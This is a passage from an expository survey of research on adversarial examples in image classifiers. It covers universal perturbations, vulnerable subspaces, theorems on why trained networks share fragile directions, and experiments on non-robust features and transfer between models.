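Jetley and colleagues next tested whether the networks depend on these directions for ordinary images. They projected each image onto a subspace, keeping only the part of the image that lies in it. A relatively small subspace spanned by the most curved directions was often enough to preserve most of the network's accuracy. The flattest directions were much less useful. They then projected several kinds of perturbation, including universal ones, onto the same subspaces. The subspaces that were most useful for classification also contained the largest share of the perturbations' length.

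They also ran DeepFool, the attack that the original universal algorithm uses, with its perturbations restricted to a chosen subspace. It needed much smaller perturbations in subspaces that the network relied on for classification than in those that were of little use. However, the subspaces where small perturbations were enough also contained more of the images' norm. A network classifies better when it receives more of the image, so part of the match between accuracy and vulnerability may come from the statistics of photographs.

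Discarding some input directions as a defense weakened one set of perturbations against AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, but left the network vulnerable. Jetley and colleagues shrank images from 227 pixels on a side to 150 and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail. Accuracy fell from 57.75% to 53.5%. DeepFool perturbations made for the unmodified network had fooled it every time, but after the resizing they fooled it on only 35.55% of images. Making the same perturbations five times as long raised the rate to 89.25%, although they were still less than 1% as long as the images.

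This finding conflicts with a proposal by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues to make networks robust by suppressing the shared curved directions. If the network also classifies by those directions, suppressing them lowers its accuracy. For the wider question about search, the finding means that a systematic weakness can be a useful feature that the network uses in too simple a way. The diamond stripes raise the frog score presumably because something like them helps the network to recognise real frogs.

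### Attacks confined to random subspaces

An attack's success inside a small subspace does not by itself show that the subspace is special. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) confined an iterated attack to random subspaces, choosing a new one for each image. Their largest test used a ResNet-50 and 10,000 ImageNet images. They also tested smaller networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

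When the attacker was restricted to a subspace with m of the input's d dimensions, the success rate depended almost entirely on ε·(m/d) for an l-infinity budget of ε, and on ε·√(m/d) for an l2 budget of ε. An attacker who can change only a tenth of the values in an image therefore needs ten times the l-infinity budget, or about 3.2 times the l2 budget, to match the success rate of one who can change them all. At the tested budgets, success dropped sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions.

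A linear scorer gives the same formulas. Under an l-infinity budget, the score shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute weights on the coordinates the attacker can change, and m randomly chosen coordinates contain on average m/d of the full sum. Under an l2 budget, the score shifts by ε times the length of the weight vector w's projection onto the subspace, which is typically √(m/d) of the length of w. Godfrey and colleagues take the close match as support for the view that adversarial examples come from nearly linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces.

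Their result provides a control for the singular-value experiment. An attacker restricted to a random subspace of 100 dimensions out of 150,528 needs a perturbation about 39 times as long as the minimal one, according to the l2 formula. For a minimal length of 50, that is about 1,940, just within the limit of 2,000 for universal perturbations. An attacker who fits a vector to each image could therefore fool many images inside almost any 100-dimensional subspace. But a vector drawn at random from the subspace of normals, without looking at the image, fooled 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a vector drawn from a random subspace, which is just noise.

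The dimension of the input matters separately from the dimension of any vulnerable subspace. In experiments reported in *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026), adversarial examples became easier to construct as input dimension increased, and the extra difficulty of causing a chosen label rather than any wrong label shrank. The paper does not determine whether these effects come mainly from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks.

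### How much holds for newer networks

The classic measurements used small or old networks. The 38% comes from CaffeNet, the 85% from LeNet, and the perpendicular counts and boundary distances from models trained on MNIST digits and Android apps. Later papers often repeat the conclusions in general terms. For example, *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes universal perturbations as a sign that the normals to the decision boundary near different inputs lie in a shared low-dimensional subspace. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues warned in 2020 that the geometric findings came mainly from images and may not carry over to data such as text, where l2 distance may mean little.

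Some recent measurements use "low-dimensional" to describe something other than directions shared between images. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) treats each colour channel of a picture as a matrix and finds that an attack changes only a few of its singular values by much. This pattern is within one perturbation, and the perturbations for two images could each have it without sharing a direction.

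Johnson and Rim measured a subspace that is specific to each input. Their convolutional MNIST network sets negative values to zero at several points, and the values it removes depend on the input. They carried the removed values at each point back through the earlier weights to the pixels, which gave seven directions out of 784 for each image. A strong set of standard attacks fooled the network on 28.01% of images. Deleting the part of each perturbation that lay in the image's seven directions reduced this rate to 9.20%, while deleting seven random directions reduced it only to 25.42%. The seven directions therefore contain much of what made these perturbations work, but they change from image to image, so the result doesn't establish a universal direction. Johnson and Rim don't claim that it extends beyond MNIST.

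The most direct recent test across models gives evidence against shared directions. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, studied 14 pretrained networks, including VGG-16, a CLIP ResNet-50 and BLIP2. They fitted a linear layer to each network to predict how strongly certain regions of the human brain respond to a picture. To find each network's most sensitive directions, they computed the Jacobian of 50 predicted responses with respect to the pixels and took its top singular vectors.

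The vulnerable directions of ordinary networks barely overlapped. The cosine between the leading directions of two networks was near zero, and the average cosine of the principal angles between their subspaces was low. One-step perturbations that strongly changed one network's predictions had little effect on the others. The directions of adversarially trained networks overlapped more, but these networks were all versions of ResNet-50, so their shared architecture may explain part of the difference.

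This result seriously challenges the idea that modern networks share their most sensitive directions, but it conflicts less clearly with the evidence for universal perturbations. McNeal and Ratan Murty changed predicted brain responses instead of labels, and they compared networks one image at a time. In the illustrative model, averaging many gradients recovers the shared direction even though any two gradients are nearly perpendicular. Likewise, the perturbation that Huang and colleagues trained on many images and encoders worked on CLIP models outside the search. A modern network's most sensitive directions at one image could therefore be mostly its own, even if it shares a weaker component with other networks that is enough for a universal attack. Testing this would require stacking the normals of several modern networks at many images and measuring how much of their length lies in a common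 subspace.

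## Proofs that trained classifiers share a vulnerable direction

Measurements can show that particular networks share vulnerable directions, but not why. Some proofs use the shape of the decision boundary to show that a universal perturbation must exist. Others use the training data to show that training produces the shared direction, and only these can explain why separately trained models would have the same weakness.

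### Flat boundaries

In their 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved that a universal direction exists if the boundary normals near most images lie close to a common subspace. To keep the formulas simple, they measured lengths in units of the minimal perturbation r(x), so that r(x) has length 1 for every image. The theorem has two assumptions:

- For almost every image, the part of r(x) that lies in some m-dimensional subspace S has a length of at least 1 − ξ.
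- The boundary is flat near each image. If a vector v, no longer than the length ρ given below, has a component of at least 1 along r(x), in either direction, then x + v or x − v gets a new label.

For any δ, there is then a vector of length at most

ρ = √(e·m) / (δ(1 − ξ)), where e is about 2.718,

that changes the label of at least 1 − δ of all images, provided that the attacker can choose its sign for each image.

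The proof draws v at random from S. For any one image, the component of v along the normal is typically about ρ/√m, and ρ is large enough for this component to reach 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. On average, a random v therefore fools the classifier on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images, so at least one vector in S must do so too. The required length grows with √m, compared with √d for random noise.

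The theorem's constants are loose. For 100 dimensions and a fooling rate of 80%, the bound is 82 times the minimal perturbation. By the earlier rough calculation for CaffeNet's normals, about 40 times is enough.

The researchers nevertheless judged the flat model insufficient for deep networks, because the networks' normals take so many dimensions to describe that the bound becomes large. With 1,000 dimensions, the bound for an 80% fooling rate on ImageNet is a length of about 13,000, not far below the length random noise needs. The theorem also guarantees only a direction and leaves the sign open, while the perturbations found in experiments work with a fixed sign.

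### Curved boundaries

Their second theorem makes no assumption about the normals. It requires an m-dimensional subspace in which the boundary curves around almost every image. Take an image x and a direction v from the subspace, and consider the flat plane through x that contains both r(x) and v. Near the image, the region with x's label must fit inside a disc in that plane. The curvature κ sets the size of the disc, and a larger κ means a smaller disc. If this holds for all but a fraction β of the directions in the subspace, there is a universal vector of length at most

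√(2·log(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ

that fools the classifier on at least 1 − δ − β of the images.

The term 1/√κ is roughly the distance an image must move sideways to leave the disc. In the earlier example, where the disc has radius 10 and the image is 1 unit inside its edge, κ is 0.05 and the term is 4.5, close to the exact distance of 4.4. The other term allows for a random v that points slightly away from the nearest part of the boundary. With 100 dimensions and δ = 0.1, it adds 4.9, for a total of about 9.4 times the minimal perturbation. The flat theorem's bound for the same dimension and fooling rate is 165.

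Increasing the dimension of the subspace worsens the bound for flat decision boundaries but improves the bound for curved ones, because a random vector in a larger subspace is closer to perpendicular to any given normal.

The curvature assumption is demanding because the disc has to contain the label's region out to the full length of the perturbation, not just at the nearest point of the boundary. The experiments on LeNet measured average curvature only at that nearest point, so they support the assumption but don't establish it. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, object that such conditions are hard to check in practice because they refer to each input's closest boundary point.

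### Bounds that can be estimated from data

Dohmatob and colleagues derived bounds from quantities that are easier to measure. They considered a two-class classifier with score f and an attacker who wants to turn positive scores negative. The attacker may choose a different perturbation for each input, but every perturbation must lie in a subspace V. The margin of an input x is f(x) divided by the length of the gradient of f at x, which would be the exact distance to the boundary if f were linear.

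Suppose that for at least 1 − δ of the inputs, a unit vector along the gradient has a projection onto V of length α or more. If f is smooth enough, the fooling rate with an l2 budget of ε is at least roughly

P(margin ≤ αε) − δ − γ,

where γ is the share of inputs with very small gradients, and α includes a correction for how quickly the gradient changes. A step of length ε inside V does about as much damage as a step of length αε straight along the gradient.

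For a random subspace of k dimensions, α is about √(k/d), which matches the pattern that Godfrey and colleagues later measured. For the k directions that best fit the gradients, at most (1 − s)/(1 − α²) of the inputs have a projection shorter than α, where s is the average share of a gradient's squared length that these directions contain. With a single direction, this is the same expression as in the theorem of Kamath and colleagues, so it is also useful only when one direction is very dominant. The bounds held in tests on two-layer networks and on a LeNet trained to separate handwritten 0s from 8s.

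Another of their theorems covers a bounded decision region whose inputs are spread evenly through its volume. A single random vector, shorter than a typical input by a factor on the order of √d, moves nearly all the inputs out of the region. This happens because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. In 10,000 dimensions, half of the volume lies in the outermost 0.007% of the radius.

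This theorem can't explain the vulnerability of image classifiers. It implies that a random vector of length about 129 would suffice for ImageNet, but a random vector roughly fifteen times as long changed only 10% of CaffeNet's labels. Natural images therefore do not meet the theorem's requirement of being spread evenly through bounded regions.

### The difference between class means

Tramèr and colleagues looked for a vulnerable direction in the data instead of the model. For a task with two classes, they averaged the inputs in each class and shifted every input towards the other class, parallel to the line between the two averages. An attacker can compute this shift without a model, using only examples of both classes and the input's label.

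Their theorem covers any classifier of the form f(x) = w · φ(x) + b, where φ turns the input into a list of features. In a linear model, φ leaves the input unchanged. In a neural network, φ consists of all the layers but the last. Let δ_φ be half the difference between the two classes' average features. The theorem has two conditions:

- The weights w point partly along δ_φ. The cosine Δ between them must be positive and much larger than the classifier's error rate.
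- φ roughly preserves the direction of the shift. When the input moves along the difference between the class means, its features must move mostly along δ_φ and only a little at right angles to it.

For a linear model, the second condition only requires the shift to be at least half the distance between the class means. A shift of half that distance moves each class's mean to the midpoint between the two means. The guarantee is weak because it only ensures that the shift fools the classifier with a probability greater than zero.

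The published proof also incorrectly limits the cosine between w and a direction perpendicular to δ_φ to at most 1 − Δ. The correct limit is √(1 − Δ²). This correction roughly doubles the penalty for sideways movement in the tested networks, so some models that met the published condition may not meet the corrected one.

The experiment doesn't depend on the proof. The researchers trained four kinds of model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s and shifted each test image by an l2 distance of 4. A person could still read the digits easily, though some images showed a faint trace of the other digit.

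| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on shifted images | Cosine Δ | Met the published condition on φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

Every linear or quadratic model whose weights did not align with the difference in means was inaccurate on this task. This suggests that accurate models of these kinds must share the weakness. The fully connected network also shared it. The convolutional network was fooled much less often, although its last layer had the highest cosine. Its earlier layers evidently change the shift's direction.

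The results were similar on two other tasks. With all ten digits and an l-infinity budget of 0.3, such a shift reduced accuracy to between 2% for the linear model and 66% for the convolutional network. On the Android apps in DREBIN, changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 features on average reduced accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a network. Perturbations did not transfer between models on the paper's variant of MNIST, so a shared direction is not inevitable for every data set.

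### A worked example with clusters

Why would a network rely on such a direction if a more robust solution were available? Suppose that inputs have 10,000 dimensions and come from 100 clusters, with negligible noise within each cluster. The cluster means are perpendicular to one another, and each has length 100. Half of the clusters have the label +1 and half have the label −1.

A linear score can classify these inputs. Let w be the sum of the 50 positive means minus the sum of the 50 negative means, divided by 10,000. An input at a positive mean scores 100²/10,000 = 1, and an input at a negative mean scores −1. The length of w is √100 · 100/10,000 = 0.1, so a step of length 10 against w brings a positive input to the boundary. That step moves the input by 1 unit along each of the 100 cluster directions, and each of these movements lowers the score by 0.01. A random step would have a typical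 cosine of 0.01 with w and would need a length of about 1,000.

A network with one neuron per cluster can be much more robust. Each neuron measures how far the input extends in the direction of its cluster's mean, and outputs zero until that distance exceeds 50. At a cluster mean, only that cluster's neuron is active, and small steps towards other clusters have no effect because they don't reach the other neurons' thresholds. A step of 50 can switch off the active neuron and reduce the score to zero, but reversing the score's sign takes a step of about 71, half the distance of 141 between two cluster means. No classifier can do better on every input, because the midpoint between two clusters with different labels can have only one label.

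The data therefore allow a classifier about seven times as robust as the linear one. Fooling a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on these clusters would also take a step of about 71. The small universal perturbation results from how a model uses the data, so the data alone don't make it unavoidable.

### Training leads to the fragile solution

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that gradient training favours fragile solutions on data of this general kind. They studied two-layer networks with the ReLU activation function, which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The output is

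N(x) = Σ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ · x + bⱼ),

and its sign gives the label. Training follows gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

The proof builds on a result by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li and by Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky. Once such a network classifies all its training examples correctly with a small enough loss, its weights keep growing, but their direction converges. The limiting direction satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order conditions for an optimum, for the problem of maximising the margin. This problem is to find the smallest weights that give every training example an output with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. The KKT conditions imply that each neuron's weights wⱼ are a weighted sum of training inputs.

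For a linear classifier, the smallest weights also put the boundary as far as possible from the closest training examples, but for a ReLU network, small weights and robustness can conflict. In the cluster example, removing the thresholds from the robust network lets its other weights shrink by half without changing its output at any cluster mean, which makes the network better by the standard of margin maximisation. But every cluster mean now lies exactly where all the other neurons switch on, so a slight push towards the 50 clusters with the opposite label activates 50 neurons at once. A step of length 20 along the universal direction is now enough to reach the boundary, down from about 71.

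Vardi and colleagues proved a general version for training inputs of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another. If each label has a constant fraction of the m examples, one vector flips the network's output on every training example when subtracted from the positive examples and added to the negative ones. This vector is a multiple of the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones, and its length is on the order of √(d/m). A wide enough network could instead require a perturbation on the order of √d to flip its output on each example.

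The proof for a positive example has three parts:

1. Every training example has an output of exactly 1 or −1. No example is safely beyond the margin.
2. Subtracting the vector doesn't increase the input to any neuron that contributes positively to the output.
3. Subtracting the vector raises the inputs to the neurons that contribute negatively. Some of them may be switched off at first, so the proof treats the step in two stages. The first part of the step brings them to the point of switching on, and the rest lowers the network's output by at least 2, from 1 to −1 or below.

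For random inputs in d dimensions, the theorem applies only to training sets of up to about √d examples, but in experiments the effect also appeared with far more. The researchers trained networks on random points with random labels, using 100 to 1,000 dimensions and up to d^1.5 examples. At least 92% of the examples ended up on or close to the margin, and adding or subtracting a single vector much shorter than √d flipped the network's classification of all of these. The results were almost the same for network widths from 100 to 8,000 neurons.

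These experiments are evidence for universality but not for transfer between models with different training sets. The labels were random, so a second training set would have had nothing in common with the first, and its vector would have been nearly perpendicular to the first one's.

### The same vector for different networks

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed this limitation by assuming that the data come from clusters. The training set can contain many examples from each of k clusters, as long as the cluster means have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. With high probability over the training set, every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the KKT conditions classifies new examples accurately. But the vector

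z = η · (sum of the positive cluster means − sum of the negative ones),

for a suitable η, flips the label of nearly every new example when the attacker subtracts it from positive inputs and adds it to negative ones. If both labels have a constant fraction of the clusters, the length of z is on the order of √(d/k). In the worked example, √(d/k) is 10. Because the sign depends on the label, z is a universal direction and not a universal vector.

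The proof uses the KKT conditions to compare how much different clusters contribute to the weights. Neurons that contribute positively to the output must together have a large component along every positive cluster mean, and the other neurons must together have one along every negative cluster mean. The nonlinear network is therefore sensitive to movement along all k cluster directions at once, like the linear classifier in the example. A step of length s along z changes the output by on the order of s·√(k/d), while the output is on the order of 1.

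This is the clearest proof that training can produce a systematic weakness in both senses. The vector z depends on the cluster means and their labels, but not on the network's width, its starting weights or the particular examples in its training set. Networks trained on separate samples from these clusters would therefore share the same vulnerable direction. By contrast, Vardi and colleagues built their vector from individual training examples, so there is no reason to expect models with different training sets to share it.

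### Why networks average their features

Frei and colleagues proved that the weights contain all the cluster directions, but their proof does not show what individual neurons learn. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that training from small starting weights aligns every active neuron with either the average of the positive cluster means or the average of the negative ones. They proved that a classifier with this structure fails under a perturbation slightly longer than 1/√k of the length of a cluster mean, but resists any perturbation slightly shorter than that. In the worked example, the threshold is 10, the same as for the linear classifier.

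Min and Vidal also proposed changing the activation function by multiplying each neuron's usual output by a power of the cosine between the input and the neuron's weights. A neuron then responds much less to inputs that only partly match its weights. A neuron whose weights point along the average of 50 cluster means has a cosine of about 0.14 with each mean, so it detects all of the clusters poorly. Min and Vidal conjectured that neurons would instead learn individual clusters, and proved that a classifier with such neurons can withstand perturbations up to about 71 in the worked example. In their experiments on real data sets, shallow networks with the new function were much more robust than ReLU networks.

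Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved the conjecture about ReLU networks in a slightly simpler setting. They fixed the second layer of weights and analyzed ordinary gradient descent over a finite number of steps, not just in the limit of infinite training. Every neuron's weights ended up close to a multiple of the sum of its class's cluster means. The network classified nearly all clean inputs correctly, but nearly none after a perturbation of length on the order of √(d/k).

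The assumptions are far from practical. With k clusters, the number of dimensions must be at least on the order of k^10, or ten billion when k is ten, ignoring the constant. However, the researchers chose these conditions to simplify the calculations, and a network trained on ten artificial clusters in only 3,072 dimensions still averaged its features as predicted.

Li and colleagues proved that if the network is trained to predict each input's cluster, instead of only its positive or negative label, gradient descent makes each neuron learn a single cluster mean. Adding up the predicted probabilities for the positive and negative clusters then gives a two-class classifier that resists perturbations on the order of √d. The detailed labels don't guarantee this robustness on their own, because a fragile network can also predict every cluster correctly, as the researchers showed by constructing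 one. The result also depends on gradient descent finding the robust network instead.

Tests on deeper networks agreed with this prediction. The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on MNIST to tell odd from even digits, and on CIFAR-10 to separate five classes from the other five. Networks trained on all ten labels were more robust on these two-way tasks than networks trained on only two. The tests used attacks fitted to each image, so they don't show whether the extra labels also removed a universal or transferable perturbation.

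The averaging results suggest that a coarse training signal can create a common weakness in evaluators in general. If a model can fit its labels without distinguishing several kinds of evidence, it may add them all together, and an attacker can then shift the input slightly along each one. Two models trained on the same coarse labels would have the same weakness even if they shared no training examples. This is an extrapolation from proofs about very simple data.

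### Networks with random weights

An untrained network can have a universal perturbation. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks with random weights. For an input of length √d in d dimensions, the output and its gradient typically both have size about 1. The gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d, so the network is almost linear at that scale. One gradient step of constant length therefore reverses the sign of the output with high probability. For an input of length 100 in 10,000 dimensions, the step has length on the order of 1.

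The researchers note that a step along one fixed direction would also work for any typical input to a network with ReLU neurons. This direction is the sum of all the neurons' weight vectors, each multiplied by the sign of that neuron's output weight. About half of the neurons are active at any given input, and the gradient there is the same sum restricted to the active neurons. A rough estimate, which treats the terms as independent random vectors, gives a cosine of about 1/√2, or 0.71, between this partial sum and the full sum. Two unrelated inputs have about half of their active neurons in common, so the cosine between their gradients is about 0.5.

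This direction comes entirely from the random weights of one network. A second random network would have its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the first, so the perturbation wouldn't transfer. The structure of a ReLU network can therefore create a weakness that holds across inputs but is specific to that network. In the theorems on clustered data, different models share the weakness because they all learn the same cluster means.

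The result for ReLU networks applies only when the network has more neurons than input dimensions, but not exponentially many. Bubeck and colleagues left open the cases of extremely wide networks and networks with several layers. Peter Bartlett's group then proved that small adversarial perturbations exist for a large family of random ReLU networks of constant depth. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) extends this research to convolutional networks. These results don't establish what happens after training, which changes the weights in ways that depend on the data.

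### Deep networks and natural data

Part of the argument about trained networks now extends to deeper ones. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* that gradient descent on a broad class of deep networks also converges in direction to a KKT point of a margin problem. Their result covers networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, as in the ResNets used in many transfer experiments. It holds only if training starts from a point where the loss is already small.

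Besides convergence to a KKT point, the argument needs a proof that one vector flips the predictions of every network that satisfies the KKT conditions. Frei and colleagues' proof relies on each neuron's weights being a sum of training inputs, which in a deep network holds for the first layer at most. Later layers combine features that also changed during training, and they can weaken or redirect a perturbation, as the convolutional network for 3s and 7s seems to have done. The theorem covers only two-layer networks, so it doesn't rule this out for deeper ones.

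The proofs also assume data very unlike photographs. With the numbers of the worked example, the condition that Frei and colleagues use limits the noise in each cluster to a length of about 0.24, compared with 100 for the cluster means. This limit becomes less strict in higher dimensions, and the condition's constants are probably much larger than necessary. But the condition also implies that a single flat boundary can separate the two labels almost perfectly, which isn't true of the pixels in ordinary image collections. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their results still hold with many more clusters, when no flat boundary can separate the labels.

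## Experiments that isolate the cause of transfer

The proofs show that a shared weakness comes from the training data, but mainly for small networks and artificial clusters. For deeper networks and photographs, the best evidence comes from experiments that change one factor at a time: the data, the features a model relies on, how it represents them, or where the attacker intervenes. Gradient alignment predicts how well a perturbation will transfer, but it doesn't explain why separately trained models have aligned gradients.

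### Training on images with seemingly wrong labels

Perturbations may transfer because they change patterns that actually predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call such patterns non-robust features. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. With two labels, +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its value correlates with the label. It is robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget, and non-robust if an attacker can remove or reverse the correlation. A faint texture that is more common in photographs of cats than of dogs could be useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so two networks trained on similar data should both learn to use the texture, and a perturbation that changes it should fool both.

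To test whether perturbations contain useful features, the researchers built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong to a person:

1. Take an image from the CIFAR-10 training set and choose a target class.
2. Perturb the image until a trained ResNet-50 assigns it to the target class. The l2 budget was 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class, and repeat for the whole training set.
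4. Train a new network on these images, then test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

They did the same with a version of ImageNet that groups some of the classes into nine categories. These are the accuracies on unperturbed test images:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Nine-category ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
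| Perturbed, fixed target class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The new networks therefore learned something true about ordinary images from perturbations that people can barely see.

The fixed-target version, in which all images of one class got the same new label, is the stricter test. With random targets, a perturbation can also strengthen robust features slightly. Goh (2019) estimated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that this accounts for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) illustrate the problem in *Discussion and Author Responses*, a reply to several critics. Their example is a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can change by only 0.1. Under random labels, the feature averages zero for both labels before the attack, but afterwards it averages 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and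 −0.1 for images labelled "dog", so a network could learn the correct rule from it. If every dog gets the label "cat" and every cat the label "dog", the averages are −0.9 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog". A network that relied on this feature would then get ordinary images wrong, so the 43.7% accuracy must come from features that a small perturbation can reverse.

To look for a link with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on the fixed-target images and separately measured how often ResNet-50's perturbations fooled normally trained networks of each design. The designs that learned more from those images were also easier to fool. But five designs are a small sample, and some other resemblance to ResNet-50 could have raised both measures.

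In another experiment, the researchers removed non-robust features from the data without changing the training procedure. They started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to the original image. The new image kept the original's label. As a result, features that the adversarially trained network ignored had no systematic relation to the labels. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with 85.4% accuracy on clean images and 21.9% under attack with an l2 budget of 0.5. A network trained on the original images scored 95.3% and 0%. When a normally trained network was used to rebuild the images, the accuracies were 87.7% and 0%. Vulnerability therefore depends on which features the data contain, although this experiment measured robustness, not transfer.

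### Perturbations made not to transfer

If useful features are what makes perturbations transfer, perturbations without them should stay with one model. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to construct some. The source was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet-18s from different random starting weights and searched for a perturbation that lowered the sum of two losses: the source's loss on the target label, and the ten other networks' average loss on the true label. The result fools the source while the other networks still classify the image correctly. The test used yet another newly trained ResNet-18:

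| Perturbation | Target label on the source | Target label on the new network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, l-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Made not to transfer, l-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, l2 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Made not to transfer, l2 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Attacks that avoided transfer were almost as effective on the source network. The illustrative model suggests why. In it, a gradient's private component is three times as long as its shared one, so an attacker who moves only along the private component still does 3/√10, or 95%, of the possible damage to the source and none to a new network. A network can therefore have many weaknesses that other networks don't share, even if ordinary attacks on it transfer well.

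Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target training experiment. A network trained on images with ordinary l2 perturbations classified 33.2% of clean test images correctly. A network trained on images with the perturbations made not to transfer classified only 2.8% correctly and gave 70.8% the shifted label. The second result is what we would expect if the network had learned from the visible content of the training images and ignored the perturbations.

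The way the perturbations were constructed may partly explain this outcome. Lowering the ten networks' loss on the true label favours patterns typical of the true class. The perturbations may therefore contain useful features of that class, although Nakkiran concludes that they contain no useful features. Since every training image has the shifted label, such patterns would push the new network further towards shifted labels.

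Engstrom and colleagues accept that these perturbations exist and say they never meant to rule them out. They claim that removing a network's idiosyncratic errors wouldn't end adversarial examples, because the useful non-robust features would remain. They also see the result as support for their account of transfer, since a new network trained on the perturbations that failed to transfer didn't learn to classify clean images. When they added Nakkiran's data to their comparison of the five designs, the new point fell on the existing trend line. The two sides differ mainly in emphasis. Ordinary attacks find many useful features, and a search with a different objective finds quirks of the same network on the same images.

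Nakkiran also built a task in which no faint pattern predicts the label. The images are all black or all white, with slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as 1, a simple linear classifier can withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images was robust after one pass through the data. Once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image. Memorising wrong labels can evidently make a network fragile even when the data has no non-robust features. Nakkiran didn't try these perturbations on a second network, so the experiment doesn't explain transfer.

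### Fragile models that use different features

Non-robust features can cause transfer only between models that use the same ones. Tramèr and colleagues built a task in which two models use different features. They began with handwritten 3s and 7s, on which a linear and a quadratic model both exceeded 98% accuracy. Perturbations with an l2 norm of 4 transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. The researchers then changed two pixels near the centre of each image so that their values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7.

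The product of the two pixels is therefore negative for a 3 and positive for a 7. A quadratic model can compute this product, but a linear model can only add up weighted pixels. If positive and negative values are equally common, each pixel averages zero for both digits, so the linear model learns nothing from either pixel and has to classify by the shape of the digit.

Both models were still easy to fool. The ordinary gradient attack worked on the linear model, and changing the centre pixels to flip the sign of their product worked on the quadratic one. Neither perturbation fooled the other model, so an attacker had to combine them to fool both. The class-mean theorem gives no guarantee for the quadratic model here, presumably because shifting an image towards the other class's average does not change the product.

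The two models had the same inputs and labels, high accuracy and little robustness, so these conditions together don't guarantee transfer. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any natural data set has a similar property. They also describe a more obvious case, in which two models each see a different part of the input. A perturbation made for one wouldn't fool the other, but a perturbation made for a model that sees the whole input would probably fool both. The example suggests that a second evaluator meant to catch the first one's errors needs to use different evidence, and that a different design may not be enough.

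### Features in superposition

Models can also use the same features but arrange them differently. A network's hidden layer produces a list of numbers, and researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions can't all be perpendicular, so the value the network computes for one feature also includes a little of the others, an effect called interference.

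A small example shows how an attacker can use it. Suppose a network receives four numbers, x₁ to x₄, each the evidence for one class, and has to choose the class with the most evidence. Its two-dimensional hidden layer stores classes 1 and 3 as opposite directions along one axis, and classes 2 and 4 as opposite directions along the other. The score of class 1 is then x₁ − x₃, and the score of class 2 is x₂ − x₄.

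For the input (1.00, 0.90, 0.10, 0.10), class 1 scores 0.90 and class 2 scores 0.80, so the network correctly chooses class 1. To turn class 1 into class 2, the best l2 perturbation changes the evidence for class i in proportion to

vᵢ · (v₂ − v₁),

where vᵢ is the direction that stores class i. The four values are −1, 1, 1 and −1. Changing every number by 0.03 in this pattern gives (0.97, 0.93, 0.13, 0.07). Class 1 still has the most evidence, but it now scores 0.84 and class 2 scores 0.86. Half of the change in the scores comes from the evidence for classes 3 and 4, which should have no effect on a choice between classes 1 and 2.

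A second network might store class 1 opposite class 4, and class 2 opposite class 3. On the perturbed input, its scores for classes 1 and 2 are 0.90 and 0.80, the same as before the attack. The two networks represent the same features and perform the same task, but the perturbation doesn't transfer. It would transfer to a rotated copy of the first network, because rotation preserves the angles between directions.

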